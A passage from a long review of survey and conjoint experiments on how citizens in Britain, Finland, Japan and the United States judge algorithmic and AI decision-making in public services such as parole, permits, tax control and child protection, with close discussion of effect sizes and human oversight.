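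The descriptions also give the error rate before mentioning the overseer, without saying whether the errors occurred before or after the overseer's work. Respondents had good reason to give a higher rating if they assumed that the overseer would catch most of the errors, but those who did so while assuming that the errors had got past the overseer were giving credit for supervision that did not work. Waldman and Martin suggest that an overseer may reassure people because someone seems to be checking. In that case, an agency could make its decisions seem more legitimate by appointing an overseer who changes none of them.

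Notifying citizens raised legitimacy by 23 points compared with providing neither notice nor oversight, about twice the further gain from adding an overseer. But respondents in the comparison condition read that the organisation "does not notify citizens or provide oversight". Real agencies rarely announce this, and it sounds like an admission of neglect. Disapproval of the apparent neglect may therefore account for part of the 23-point difference.

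In a companion study of decisions by companies, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) found that common procedures such as notices and impact statements did not generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. When the decisions had bad outcomes, only particularly robust procedures helped. People may expect different things of companies and governments, but the result suggests that simply telling citizens about an algorithm is a weak safeguard.

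### Services for the public and services for one person

Of the five decisions, only parole and health services concern a particular person. The other three distribute repairs, money or police officers among places. Gesk and Leyer (2022) examined a similar difference in *Artificial intelligence in public services* and found that people were more willing to accept AI in general services, which are for the public as a whole, than in specific services, which are for an individual.

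The distinction is about individual treatment, so this is not evidence about stakes. These examples show that either kind of service can have high or low stakes.

| | General service | Specific service |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Timing the watering of a park | Renewing a library card |
| High stakes | Choosing where ambulances wait | Arranging home care after a stroke |

If people objected to AI because of the stakes, they should be wary of letting it position ambulances, since people could die if the location is bad. They might accept AI for ambulances but want a person to arrange the home care if their objection was that they wanted individual treatment. The library card would then be the only puzzling case, because renewing one concerns a particular person but requires no judgement about her. People may want individual treatment only when their circumstances could change the answer,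 in which case they would be objecting to AI exercising discretion.

The two explanations are easy to confuse because specific services often have high stakes for their users. A badly placed ambulance station may do more harm in total, but it spreads the risk over thousands of people, most of whom will never notice it. A wrong home care decision affects someone who knows exactly what she has lost and is more likely to have relevant information that the system lacks.

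In Waldman and Martin's experiment, the program's legitimacy ratings were 7.5 to 9.6 points lower for the two more important decisions about places than for the decision about potholes. Importance can therefore matter even when a decision doesn't single out an individual. Ratings fell further for the decisions about individuals, which concerned parole and health services, but these decisions were also more important. The experiment included no minor decision about an individual, such as whether to issue a library card, so it did not test how much individual treatment matters when little is at stake.

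### Nursing-care plans in Japan

In an online experiment in Japan, Naomi Aoki tested whether a promise of human involvement affects public trust in AI used to prepare nursing-care plans, a service where individual treatment matters a great deal. Trust was higher when people received that assurance (*The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"*, 2021).

A nursing-care plan sets out what help a person receives, such as how often someone comes to bathe them or whether they spend part of the week at a day centre. The stakes are high because a poor plan can cause harm that revising it can't undo. An elderly woman whose plan leaves out help with bathing, for example, may fall while washing alone and break her hip. A good plan also depends on facts that may be missing from her file, such as whether her daughter can still lift her.

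Aoki's experiment suggests that a promise of human involvement can increase trust in a high-impact service. It does not show that the promise matters more there than in routine processing, because Aoki studied only one service. A researcher could test this by giving the same assurance about care plans and about something trivial, such as reminders of refuse collection days, and comparing how much trust increases in each case. Waldman and Martin made a similar comparison, but the human overseer in their study had a different role, and they asked about legitimacy rather than trust.

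In both experiments, respondents read about a sentence describing the human's role. They could not tell how many care plans an official handled in a day, whether she could reject the system's proposal or whether she ever did. Writing that sentence takes an agency almost no effort, while a real review of each plan could take an hour. If people respond mainly to the promise of human involvement, measures of trust will not show whether the agency keeps it.

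Aoki also measured trust rather than acceptance, so her result is better evidence of how an agency can reassure people than of which uses they find appropriate.

### How much of a decision people would give to AI

Haesevoets and colleagues ran three studies on how much of a decision people in the United Kingdom think should belong to AI. They recruited respondents through Prolific, an online research panel. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts. Respondents preferred AI to give these groups information and advice rather than decide by itself.

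These studies are about policymaking. A government deciding whether to build a reservoir can consult ministers, residents, engineers and an AI model, and give more weight to some than to others. An official deciding one woman's sickness benefit applies existing rules, and residents have no vote on her case. A preference for giving AI little weight in policy therefore does not show how much autonomy people would let it have in administering benefits.

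The researchers also asked how AI contributes to three kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on who has a say, throughput legitimacy on how the process works, and output legitimacy on how good the results are. Respondents thought AI contributed less to legitimacy than the human decision-makers did, and that AI, like human experts, contributed more to output legitimacy than to the other two kinds. They seem to have thought of AI as a technical adviser that may be useful but does not represent anyone.

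Respondents also considered AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological charge. A decision's ideological charge is separate from its stakes. The height of a flood barrier may put thousands of homes at risk without dividing people by ideology, while renaming a street after a politician can divide a town even though nobody loses much. If ideology drives acceptance, people might welcome AI advice on the barrier and reject it on the street name, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the stakes alone.

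In 2026 Haesevoets and colleagues published a study of 801 public servants in the United Kingdom, who on average preferred AI to have about 25 per cent of the weight in policy decisions. The sample did not include the general public, so the figure is not an estimate of public acceptance. Public servants know more about how government makes decisions, but they also have a personal interest in how much of the work stays with people. The average could also hide disagreement, since it would be the same if everyone chose 25 per cent or if half chose zero and half chose 50.

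It is also unclear what 25 per cent would mean in individual cases. An agency with 1,000 benefit applications could let software decide 250 of them without any official looking at them, and leave the other 750 to officials. Or officials could decide all 1,000 and give the software's recommendation a quarter of the weight each time, in which case the recommendation would change the result only when the decision was fairly close.

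Denmark's illness benefit systems are an example of the first arrangement, since they decide most cases without an official. The public servants' answer does not mean that these systems decide too many cases, because the share of cases software decides is different from the weight it has within each decision. The public servants were also answering a question about policy. Someone might want AI to have little influence on how generous sickness benefit should be, but be happy for software to apply the resulting rules to almost every claim.

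### What random assignment adds

Real software for pothole repairs and for parole may differ in accuracy, data and supervision as well as in the importance of the decisions. Waldman and Martin randomly assigned error rates, data sources and oversight in their experiment, so both kinds of decision had the same mix of these features, apart from chance. The same people rated both. The lower legitimacy of parole decisions therefore cannot be due to a higher stated error rate or a different group of respondents. Because the researchers varied oversight independently of the decision, they could also show that an overseer made more difference for parole. This would be hard to see in real services, where agencies may already supervise important decisions more closely.

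The word "parole" suggests an important decision, but it also brings to mind crime, punishment and a prisoner whom respondents may or may not pity. Random assignment therefore shows that something about parole makes people value oversight more, but not that the stakes are the reason.

A more precise experiment would keep the service the same and vary only the loss. Every respondent could read about parole, with the same program, error rate and overseer, but a wrong refusal would keep the prisoner inside for another week in some descriptions and another two years in others. To test reversibility, the researchers could also vary whether the board reviews the case again after a month or not until the sentence ends. If the overseer still added more legitimacy when the possible loss was two years than when it was a week, the subject of the decision could not explain the difference.

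## Parking permits and work visas in the United Kingdom

Between 19 and 23 December 2019, Horvath and colleagues asked 2,143 people in the United Kingdom to compare pairs of systems for deciding permit applications. The system with more human involvement was sometimes less accurate or more expensive, so choosing human oversight could mean giving something up, which it does not in most opinion surveys. The respondents came from Dynata, a commercial online panel, and resembled the population in the 2011 census.

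Each respondent made five choices about work visas and five about residents' parking permits. For parking, the researchers randomly assigned about half the respondents to permits based on location, which involve limited discretion, and the rest to permits based on need, which involve large discretion. A display error affected 185 people, which left 1,958 respondents for visas, 925 for location-based permits and 996 for need-based permits.

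In each description, an administrator processed the application and a computer algorithm made 100, 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the decision. The researchers report these levels as human involvement of none, 25, 50 or 75 per cent. Respondents therefore always saw a system that involved both a person and an algorithm, even when the reported human involvement was "none".

### How much each feature mattered

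The table gives the AMCEs in percentage points. An asterisk marks effects significant only at the 10 per cent level. The 1-point effects are not statistically significant, and the rest are significant at the 5 per cent level or better.

| Change in the system | Work visa | Parking, limited discretion | Parking, large discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement from none to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4* |
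| Human involvement from none to 50% | +3* | +1 | +1 |
| Human involvement from none to 75% | +4 | +3* | +1 |
| Accuracy from 80% to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Accuracy from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost from £10 to £50 | – | −10 | −9 |
| Cost from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost from £10 to £1,000 | −20 | – | – |
| No right of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
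| Private company develops the algorithm, instead of government | −5 | – | – |
| Personal data not shared | – | +7 | +8 |

Raising human involvement from none to 75 per cent made respondents 4 points more likely to choose a visa system. Raising accuracy from 80 to 99 per cent added 18 points, and removing the right of appeal subtracted 9. Accuracy and appeal also mattered more than human involvement for both kinds of parking permit. Human involvement had even less effect on fairness ratings. It made visa systems seem slightly fairer at 75 per cent and had no detectable effect for parking permits.

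The University of Exeter's press statement, *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, takes its title from one of the smallest effects in the table. It also reports that cost and accuracy mattered more to people.

That ranking depends partly on the ranges the researchers chose. A visa system lost 20 points when its cost rose to £1,000, and a parking system lost almost as much when its cost rose to £100. Respondents seem to have reacted more to whether a price was the highest on offer than to the amount in pounds. The article is also unclear about who would pay. Its list of features describes the cost as a charge to the applicant, but its sample screen for visas describes it as a cost to the government. The difference matters because a £1,000 fee could stop someone from applying but would hardly affect a taxpayer.

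Inattention may also have reduced the effects, since only 479 respondents passed all three attention checks. Random answers shrink every effect in the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. But a hurried respondent can take in "£10" more easily than a sentence about an administrator and a percentage, so inattention may have reduced the effect of human involvement more than the effects of the other features. Horvath and colleagues found consistent results among the more attentive respondents, though the estimates were less precise.

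### An accurate algorithm or more human involvement

Suppose the Home Office, the ministry that issues visas, can choose between two systems that differ only in human involvement and accuracy. In the first, officials make 75 per cent of the decision and accuracy is 80 per cent. In the second, an algorithm makes the whole decision and accuracy is 99 per cent. Compared with a fully automated system that is 80 per cent accurate, the first gains 4 points and the second gains 18, which puts the second ahead by 14. If the effects add up, people would choose the second system over the first about 64 per cent of the time.

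The effects of individual features might not add up, for example if human involvement mattered most when the algorithm was poor. The researchers also estimated effects for particular combinations of features, and with those estimates the automated system's lead shrinks only slightly, to about 13 points. A prediction based on averages can still be wrong about the majority, as the earlier sign-off example showed.

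The automated system could keep its lead with one serious flaw, but not with several. Without a right of appeal, it would lose 9 points and still be ahead by 5. If a private company had also developed the algorithm and nobody could find out how it worked, the system would lose another 8 points and fall behind by 3.

The accuracy figures are also evidence about why people want an official involved. They described the algorithm, so a respondent who expected officials to correct its mistakes should have cared less about its accuracy when officials made most of the decision. If accuracy mattered in proportion to the algorithm's share of the decision, raising accuracy to 99 per cent would add about 17 points to a visa system with no human involvement but only about 4 to one with 75 per cent human involvement, a drop of 13 points. The estimated drop is 2 points, with a standard error of 2.

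Respondents apparently took the figure as the accuracy of the whole process. If so, they gave human involvement 4 points even though it did not make the decisions more accurate, which suggests they wanted respect more than better outcomes. But some may have doubted the figure or not considered the two features together.

### A share of the decision or the final say

Human involvement mattered far more in a recent experiment on hiring. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States through Prolific for *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* The article gives no exact fieldwork dates, but the study received ethical approval in May 2026. Each person made eight choices between systems that might evaluate their job application.

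In some of these systems, AI decided alone. In others, it screened applicants before a human decided among those who passed, or it made suggestions to a human who decided. The two arrangements with a human added 26 and 29 points compared with AI deciding alone. Reducing wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent of qualified applicants also added about 29 points. Human review after a rejection added 16.

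The studies differ in country, year and subject, and the American one did not include cost. Its respondents were also judging systems that might decide their own applications, whereas few of the British respondents would ever need a work visa. But the wording is probably an important reason for the gap. Wang and colleagues stated who decided, while Horvath and colleagues divided the decision into percentages, and it is hard to picture an algorithm making 25 per cent of a visa decision.

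Wang and colleagues also found that, when a human decided, AI's earlier role made a difference of only 3 points. People may care a good deal about who has the final say and much less about how humans and AI share the work. The British percentages describe how the work is shared, so they may understate how much people value having an official decide. An experiment on tax control in Finland did find a larger effect of human involvement.

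Even so, an employer could not assume that greater accuracy would make up for removing the human. Wang and colleagues warn against treating effects on the same scale as rates at which people would trade one feature for another.

### Human involvement did little to offset other flaws

Horvath and colleagues expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of systems that were inaccurate, expensive, secretive, closed to appeal or privately developed. They estimated 66 combinations of human involvement with another feature across the three tasks. Five were significant at the 10 per cent level, fewer than the six or seven expected by chance.

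The clearest exception concerned the cost of parking permits with limited discretion. Raising the cost from £10 to £100 reduced support by 7 points less with 75 per cent human involvement than with no human involvement. The researchers suggest that people accepted the higher price because it paid for more human work. But the difference for permits with large discretion was only 2 points and not statistically significant, even though judging an applicant's caring responsibilities would presumably take an official longer than checking her address.

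There is only slight evidence that a right of appeal reduces the need for an official in the original decision. For visas, human involvement added 3 to 4 points more when no appeal was possible, but only one of the three estimates was significant even at the 10 per cent level. Parking permits showed no consistent pattern.

Wang and colleagues tested more precisely whether people value safeguards for correcting errors. If they do, an appeal should become more valuable as wrongful rejections become more common. But the value of an appeal barely changed as the rate of wrongful rejections rose from 10 to 30 per cent, and the analysis ruled out a change of more than about 3 points in either direction. The advantage of human involvement did not grow either, at 29 points with the lower error rate and 24 with the higher one.

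These results are evidence against the idea that job seekers want humans involved only to correct mistakes, although applicants may also have doubted that an appeal would work in an organisation that made so many mistakes. Rejected job seekers can also apply to other employers, whereas people refused a UK visa have no alternative to the Home Office.

### Visas and parking permits compared

If people accept less automation as the stakes rise, human involvement should raise acceptance more for work visas than for parking permits, because someone wrongly refused a visa can lose a job and the chance to live in the country. But 75 per cent human involvement raised acceptance by only 4 points for visas, compared with 3 points for parking permits with limited discretion.

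The sample sizes imply a standard error of just under 2 points for this difference. The true effect for visas could therefore be anywhere from about 3 points smaller to about 5 points larger than the effect for parking. That range is consistent with a modest effect of stakes but not a large one, at least for human involvement as the experiment described it.

The two tasks also differ in who is affected. Respondents might need a parking permit themselves, but they were judging visas for other people. They may want an official to handle a stranger's visa for opposite reasons. Some may hope the official will show compassion to an applicant with an unusual history, while others may hope the official will spot a forged document that the algorithm missed.

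An average marginal component effect (AMCE) averages over the other features of both competing options, which also varied, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* specifies. About a third of the visa systems cost £1,000, and respondents who focused on avoiding them would have given less attention to who made the decision. The parking task had no £1,000 option, so the estimates for the two services could have differed even if attitudes to human involvement were the same.

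The effect of accuracy differed more between the tasks than the effect of human involvement did. Raising accuracy to 99 per cent added 18 points for visas and 11 for parking with large discretion, a statistically significant difference. People may mainly want high-stakes decisions to be correct, whoever makes them. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, found that performance also mattered when about 9,000 respondents chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers for bank loans and for releasing defendants before trial. The most important measure of performance was efficiency, meaning fewer loan defaults or less crime by released defendants.

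Accuracy added 11 points when parking permits depended on need, compared with 15 when they depended on location. Stakes do not explain this difference, because carers have more to lose. Perhaps an accuracy rate means less to people when the decision requires judgement. A council can check where an applicant lives, but two reasonable officials may disagree about whether she needs to park there.

### People who prefer dealing with an official

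Before respondents chose between systems, Horvath and colleagues asked how likely they would be to use a smartphone app for a task such as reporting a pothole or applying for a passport. The scale ran from full contact with an administrator to doing everything on the app. People less inclined to use the app chose visa systems with no human involvement 47 per cent of the time and those with 75 per cent human involvement 54 per cent of the time. Among people more inclined to use it, the level of human involvement made almost no difference.

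The article's text reports that people more inclined to use the app chose visa systems near 50 per cent of the time at every level of human involvement, but a figure in the appendix shows them choosing systems with no human involvement 60 per cent of the time. The text must be right, because each choice selects one of two systems, so the percentages for the four equally common levels have to average about 50, and the other three are 49, 50 and 50.

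In the visa task, people who like to deal with an official in their own affairs also wanted more human involvement in decisions about strangers than people more inclined to use the app did (p = 0.04). The difference was not statistically significant for parking. People more inclined to use the app also tended to be younger, so age may explain part of the difference. Knowledge of AI, which the researchers measured with a short quiz on what counts as AI, made no significant difference in any task.

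### The supposed limit of 25 per cent

For parking permit decisions with large discretion, 25 per cent human involvement added 4 points, while 50 and 75 per cent added only 1 each. Horvath and colleagues conclude that respondents preferred to cap human involvement at 25 per cent, but the evidence for a cap is weak.

The article's table lists the 4-point gain as significant only at the 10 per cent level, but it also gives a standard error of 1 point, which would make the result much more significant, so at least one of these figures is probably a misprint. The researchers had also predicted a steady rise with human involvement, not a peak. They estimated nine effects of human involvement across the three tasks, and about one of the nine would reach the 10 per cent level by chance even if human involvement made no difference.

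A cap also requires support to fall after 25 per cent. The fall from 4 points to 1 has a standard error of about 1.4 points, judging by the sample size, so its statistical significance is borderline. A peak also does not appear when the researchers divide respondents into groups. The table shows how often each group chose discretionary parking systems with a given level of human involvement.

| Respondents | None | 25% | 50% | 75% |
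|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less inclined to use technology | 47% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More inclined to use technology | 51% | 51% | 49% | 49% |
| Less knowledge of AI | 50% | 49% | 50% | 51% |
| More knowledge of AI | 53% | 49% | 49% | 45% |

People less inclined to use technology liked 75 per cent human involvement best, while those who knew more about AI liked none best. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, but an average near zero can conceal opposing preferences. Carers, for example, might want an official to hear their case, while their neighbours might prefer a system that makes fewer exceptions. The researchers suggest studying whether people with a demonstrable need have different preferences.

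The safest reading is that extra human involvement added little or nothing for discretionary permits. It may not have added less than it did for permits with limited discretion, since the two estimates at 75 per cent differ by 2 points, with a standard error of about 2.

### Distrust of official discretion

In its statement, the University of Exeter attributes the result for discretionary permits to concern about human bias, and concludes that people favour AI when officials seem to have too much discretion. The experiment included no questions about bias or about how much discretion was too much. The explanation is still plausible for parking, because the spaces are scarce and the applicants are neighbours.

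Suppose a street has 40 spaces and 60 households that want a permit. If the permits go to the households closest to the spaces, anyone can check the result with a map. If an official judges who needs a space most, a resident without a permit cannot tell whether her neighbour got one because he has a sick mother or because he has a friend at the council. The official may also favour whoever writes the most persuasive letter. Each exception leaves one fewer space for everyone else, so residents have reason to worry about mistakes in their neighbours' favour as well as about being refused themselves.

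An algorithm would apply the same criteria to all 60 households, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh the needs of a family with a disabled child against those of a night-shift worker. If the system learned from past decisions, it could also repeat any favouritism in them, and residents might find that harder to notice than favouritism by a single official.

Other experiments suggest that people do associate software with impartiality. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (2024), studied decisions about which patients should come first. Participants, including 50 UK residents in the first study, thought computer programs were more capable than staff of making decisions free from bias and error, and staff more capable of thought and feeling. People preferred a program when it performed better than staff, especially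 on bias and errors. A wrong decision about priority can do a patient lasting harm, so people could prefer a program even when the stakes were high.

Johnson and Zhang (2025), in *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, asked parents in the United States about allocating scarce school tutoring. Parents considered algorithms fairer than traditional methods, such as rules, lotteries and professional judgement. They were divided by class and politics over how fair it was to rely on a school counsellor's judgement.

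People may choose an impartial procedure and still dislike what it decides. In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) ran an online experiment on decisions that redistribute money, which have no objectively correct answer. According to Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, most participants preferred an algorithm to decide but were happier with human decisions. A council that adopted an algorithm because residents asked for impartiality could therefore receive more complaints after issuing parking permits.

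Distrust may also depend on which official people imagine. *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, by Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey, reports a conjoint experiment on government services in which people's preference for an official over AI depended on who the official was. Horvath and colleagues described their official only as an administrator, so one respondent may have pictured a patient clerk who listens to carers and another may have pictured one who gives permits to friends.

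## Tax control in Finland

Tax control is how a tax office checks whether people have paid what they owe. Officials choose returns to examine, audit them, and may then charge extra tax and a penalty. For *AI in Taxation*, Aula, Hillo and Erkkilä (2026) used a conjoint experiment and a vignette experiment to ask 1,072 people in Finland to judge the use of AI in this work. Park (박, 2026) reports the main conjoint results in *AI가 결정한 겁니다* ("AI decided it"), a column in the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo. The column gives no fieldwork dates or margins of error. It also gives no figures from the vignette experiment, so the rest of this section covers only the conjoint experiment.

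Respondents were 22.6 percentage points less likely to choose a system that decided without an official's check than one that only made recommendations to an official. They were 19.9 points less likely to choose a system developed by a private company than one developed by the government. Secrecy about the source code and how the system worked lowered the likelihood by 13.5 points, and the use of private data from social media or online platforms lowered it by 11.3. The margin of error on each figure would be about 5 points even if each person made only one choice, so all four effects are too large to be due to chance. The 2.7-point difference between the first two effects could be due to chance.

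The comparison between recommending and deciding leaves out official sign-off, so the 22.6-point loss does not show whether people would be satisfied with sign-off, or whether a right to human review afterwards would reduce that loss.

An official's check might also not make up for a system's other faults. If the effects add up, a secret system from a private company loses 33.4 points even when it only makes recommendations. An open, government-built system that decides alone loses 22.6 points, so people would choose it over the secret one about 61 per cent of the time.

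### Why the official mattered more than in Britain

In the British permit study, raising human involvement from none to 75 per cent increased support by only 4 percentage points in the case of work visas. The table compares that effect and three others with their nearest Finnish equivalents, each expressed as a loss of support in percentage points.

| Change in the system | British permits, 2019 | Finnish tax control | Finnish effect as a multiple of the British one |
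|---|---|---|---|
| Less human involvement | 4 (visas) | 22.6 | 5.7 |
| Private instead of government developer | 5 (visas) | 19.9 | 4.0 |
| No information about how the system works | 3 (visas) | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Sharing personal data (Britain) or using private online data (Finland) | 7 to 8 (parking) | 11.3 | about 1.5 |

All four effects are larger in Finland than in Britain. The description of the official can't explain all of the difference, because it could hardly have made people object more to private companies. The ratio of the Finnish effect to the British one is highest for human involvement, but the British effect of 4 points has a margin of error of about 2, so the true ratio could easily be the same as those for private development and secrecy.

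The wording is still the most likely reason human involvement mattered so little in Britain. British respondents compared how much of a decision an administrator would make, and never had to consider a decision made without one. Finnish respondents could see that an official would check the result in only one of the two systems.

The American hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. It also stated plainly who made the decision, and it found an even larger effect of having a human decide. A large effect can therefore occur outside Finland and in decisions unrelated to tax enforcement.

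Cost and accuracy may have drawn British respondents' attention away from the official. Park mentions neither among the features of the Finnish systems. If they were absent, Finnish respondents had more reason to base their choice on the official's check, but a rough calculation suggests that removing cost and accuracy from the British study would raise the effect of human involvement only from 4 points to 6 or 7. Suppose some British respondents looked only at cost, others looked only at accuracy, and both groups considered the remaining features only to break a tie. Someone who always took the cheaper visa system would choose £10 systems 67 points more often than £1,000 ones. The measured gap was 20 points, so at most 30 per cent of respondents could have chosen this way. The same reasoning gives 27 per cent for accuracy. These two groups would ignore the remaining features in two choices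 out of three, so those features could affect 62 per cent of all choices. Removing cost and accuracy would then increase the remaining effects by about 60 per cent.

The missing accuracy figure could matter more if respondents assumed that a system makes more mistakes when nobody checks it. The 22.6 points would then include a preference for accuracy. In Britain, raising accuracy from 80 to 99 per cent added 18 points for visas, and human involvement added 4. The total of 22 is close to the Finnish figure. The match is probably a coincidence, but it shows that assumptions about accuracy could have a large enough effect to matter. However, Wang and colleagues told respondents how often each system wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and still found that human involvement had a large effect.

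Because tax control is a form of enforcement, respondents could be either more or less willing to accept automation. A visa applicant asks the state for something, while a tax audit can happen to anyone who files a return and carries a suspicion of wrongdoing. Finnish respondents could imagine being under suspicion themselves, whereas few British respondents would ever apply for a work visa. But people may also think of tax control as catching cheats. *Survey results indicate strong citizen trust in tax revenue* (2026), the Finnish Tax Administration's summary of a survey it commissioned, reports that 87 per cent of respondents condemned tax evasion. Someone who thinks mainly of other people's evasion might welcome a system that enforces the rules without fatigue or leniency.

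The same survey found that the public regards the tax agency as very trustworthy. An OECD study also found that Finns' trust in public administration remains high by international standards, according to the Finnish government (Valtioneuvosto, *Suomalaisten luottamus julkiseen hallintoon on edelleen kansainvälisesti korkeaa*, 2026). Pickering and colleagues found that people who trusted their government were more supportive of AI in administration. High trust could still explain both of the largest Finnish effects, because a conjoint experiment measures how much worse one system seems than another. People who trust tax officials have more to lose when a system replaces them, and people who trust the state have more reason to prefer it to a private company.

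Worries about suppliers may have added to the effect of private development. In autumn 2025 the Finnish innovation fund Sitra and the technology company Reaktor held an online discussion about AI in public services, with nearly 6,500 participants. Sitra's *Suomalaiset odottavat tekoälyn käytöltä julkisissa palveluissa läpinäkyvyyttä, eurooppalaisuutta ja hallinnan säilymistä ihmisillä* (2026) reports that participants preferred Finnish and European systems and wanted data to stay in Finland or the EU. A respondent who read "private company" might have thought of a large American firm. However, the participants were self-selected, and Reaktor could profit from a preference for Finnish suppliers.

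The date may matter too, since the British study took place before most people had used a chatbot. Both studies with large effects appeared in 2026 and described the human's role clearly, so the date, the wording or both could explain their results. A researcher could test this by repeating the British experiment today. Half the respondents would see the original percentages, and the other half would read either that an official checks each decision before it takes effect or that nobody does. A gap of 15 points or more between the two versions would show that the British study had measured how people prefer to divide the work and had missed the demand for an official.

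Until someone runs that test, the difference between 4 and 22.6 points is weak evidence of how stakes affect acceptance. A wrongly refused work visa is worse than most tax bills, so the seriousness of tax control may not be why Finns want an official.

### Child protection, as citizens and senior officials see it

A second Finnish study, *Algorithmic governance* (2025), used randomised survey experiments to compare the views of 842 top-level public administrators with those of a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. Both groups judged automated decision-making in child protection, where the stakes of both kinds of error are high. A false alarm can lead to the investigation of a family that has done nothing wrong, and a missed danger can leave a child with a violent parent.

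The experiments varied whether the algorithm was transparent and whether humans had discretion over the decision. Both features made automated decisions seem more legitimate to citizens and administrators, with larger effects among administrators.

Administrators exercise discretion themselves, so they may understand better what a service loses without it. They also have a professional interest in keeping it. They may also have read the descriptions more carefully. Random answers shrink the effects in any large survey, and senior officials answering questions about their own field are less likely to give them.

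Administrators who design systems according to their own views are unlikely to underestimate how much transparency and discretion matter to the public. They could still misjudge why the public values discretion. For example, a rule that lets social workers override the algorithm would satisfy an official who wants staff to handle unusual cases well, but under that rule a parent who wants someone to listen to her might never speak to anyone.

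Officials and the public do not always want the same features. *Future of Tax Audits* (Zieser, Brezina and Eberhartinger) surveyed taxpayers and tax auditors about electronic audits. Taxpayers were more willing to accept an electronic audit if the tax office could not follow it with a conventional audit of the same period. Auditors supported electronic audits less when they included this or other features that taxpayers liked, and felt they were losing power. Both reactions are understandable, since taxpayers want to know that the matter is closed and auditors want to be able to reopen it if they later find a second set of accounts.

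In child protection, the two groups may have agreed because discretion both protects families and gives officials power. But the feature taxpayers wanted most in electronic audits takes power away from officials.

### Small and large decisions in one tax office

The Finnish conjoint experiment concerned tax control, and its results should not be extended to everything a tax office does. Most contact with a tax office is routine. In Finland, the office sends people a return already filled in with data from employers, banks and others, and anyone who finds no mistake can leave it as it is. Few people would want an official to approve each of these returns, although the Finnish results do not cover this.

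Suppose a woman in Tampere has a part-time job and runs a small café. The amounts in the table are invented, but they show how much the stakes can vary for one taxpayer in a single year.

| What the tax office does | Mistake | Cost to her | How she can put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the rate at which her employer withholds tax | The rate is 2 points too high | €40 a month | She orders a new tax card and gets the money back later |
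| Fills in her return | A deduction for travel to work is missing | €150 | She adds it before the deadline |
| Chooses her for an audit | A risk score is wrong | Two weeks of paperwork and €1,500 for an accountant | Nobody returns the time |
| Charges extra tax and a penalty | A loan from her brother looks like undeclared sales | €14,000 | She appeals, but the café may close before she wins |

Several of these rows already involve automation. Yrittäjät's *How the Tax Administration and PRH use AI* (2026), a news article from the Finnish entrepreneurs' federation, describes a voice bot that the tax agency launched in late 2025. The bot collects the details for a tax card on an official's behalf, but only for uncomplicated wage or pension income. The University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* describes a machine-learning tool that sorts Finnish taxpayers into risk categories,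 which the agency uses to decide whom to audit first. Authorities in other countries are also automating some of the more serious decisions. *Governing AI in Tax Administration* (Shams, 2026) lists audit selection, fraud detection and penalties among the growing uses.

The name of a decision is also a poor guide to its stakes. A €50 charge for filing a return late is a penalty, but the rule is simple and the tax office can easily refund the money. Its stakes are closer to those of the missing travel deduction than to those of the €14,000 bill, even though the law may put the charge and the bill in the same chapter.

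The stakes therefore depend on the particular decision, and asking whether people accept "AI in taxation" combines decisions that they would probably judge very differently. A single oversight rule for a whole agency has the same problem. Suppose a tax office handles five million returns a year and an official spends six minutes checking each one. The checks would take 500,000 hours, enough to spend 25 hours on each of 20,000 audits instead. The woman in Tampere would gain almost nothing from a six-minute check of a return that she can correct herself, but 25 hours on an audit might give an official time to call her brother about the loan.

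Finland's tax agency needs to cut its operating costs by 18 per cent by 2028, according to *AI in Finnish Tax Administration* (Pikkarainen, 2026). Pikkarainen, a programme director at the agency, includes decision-making among the manual tasks in which AI should bring savings. Automating more tax cards would probably cause little public objection, but automating the €14,000 bill without an official's check would mean adopting the arrangement that reduced acceptance of a system by 22.6 points.

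Many of the changes in tax administration concern which cases deserve attention. Ihalainen (2025), in *Valikointiin perustuva verotuksen toimittaminen ja veron määrääminen*, a Finnish thesis in tax law, traces the move from examining every case to automated assessment with checks on selected cases. OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) describes a wider shift among tax administrations from calculating tax towards predicting risks. Selection determines whether a taxpayer ends the year in the second row of the table or the fourth, although it can look like an internal office matter because it takes no money from anyone.

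A minor mistake can also lead to serious consequences. If a bank reports the brother's loan under the wrong code, the error might first appear as an odd figure on a return that the woman barely reads. A risk-scoring system could then treat the figure as a sign of evasion, and an auditor who sees the high score might begin by assuming that something is wrong. The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* describes how automation can leave citizens to check the administration's work. This is reasonable for a missing travel deduction, but it is a much weaker safeguard if the taxpayer doesn't know that the figure she overlooks will also affect her risk score.

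The easy decisions that tax offices can automate often also have low stakes. In other public services, easy decisions can have high stakes. Kalevi Sorsa -säätiö's *Selvitys* (2026) describes how Norway's welfare agency, Nav, began automating sickness benefit decisions in 2018. An employee could previously handle more than a hundred cases a day. With the easier cases automated, the number fell below ten, because the remaining cases take longer. Nav's staff now have more time for difficult claims, but an easy claim can be just as important to the person who makes it.

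## Tax, welfare and bail compared in one British experiment

The Finnish conjoint experiment covered only tax control, so it could not show whether people react differently to AI when more is at stake. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared three services in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a working paper from May 2025. Each of 1,198 people in the United Kingdom read and rated one description of tax administration, one of welfare benefits and one of bail (the decision on whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in custody), giving 3,594 ratings. The respondents came from Prolific's online panel and resembled the population in sex, age and political affiliation, but were not a random sample.

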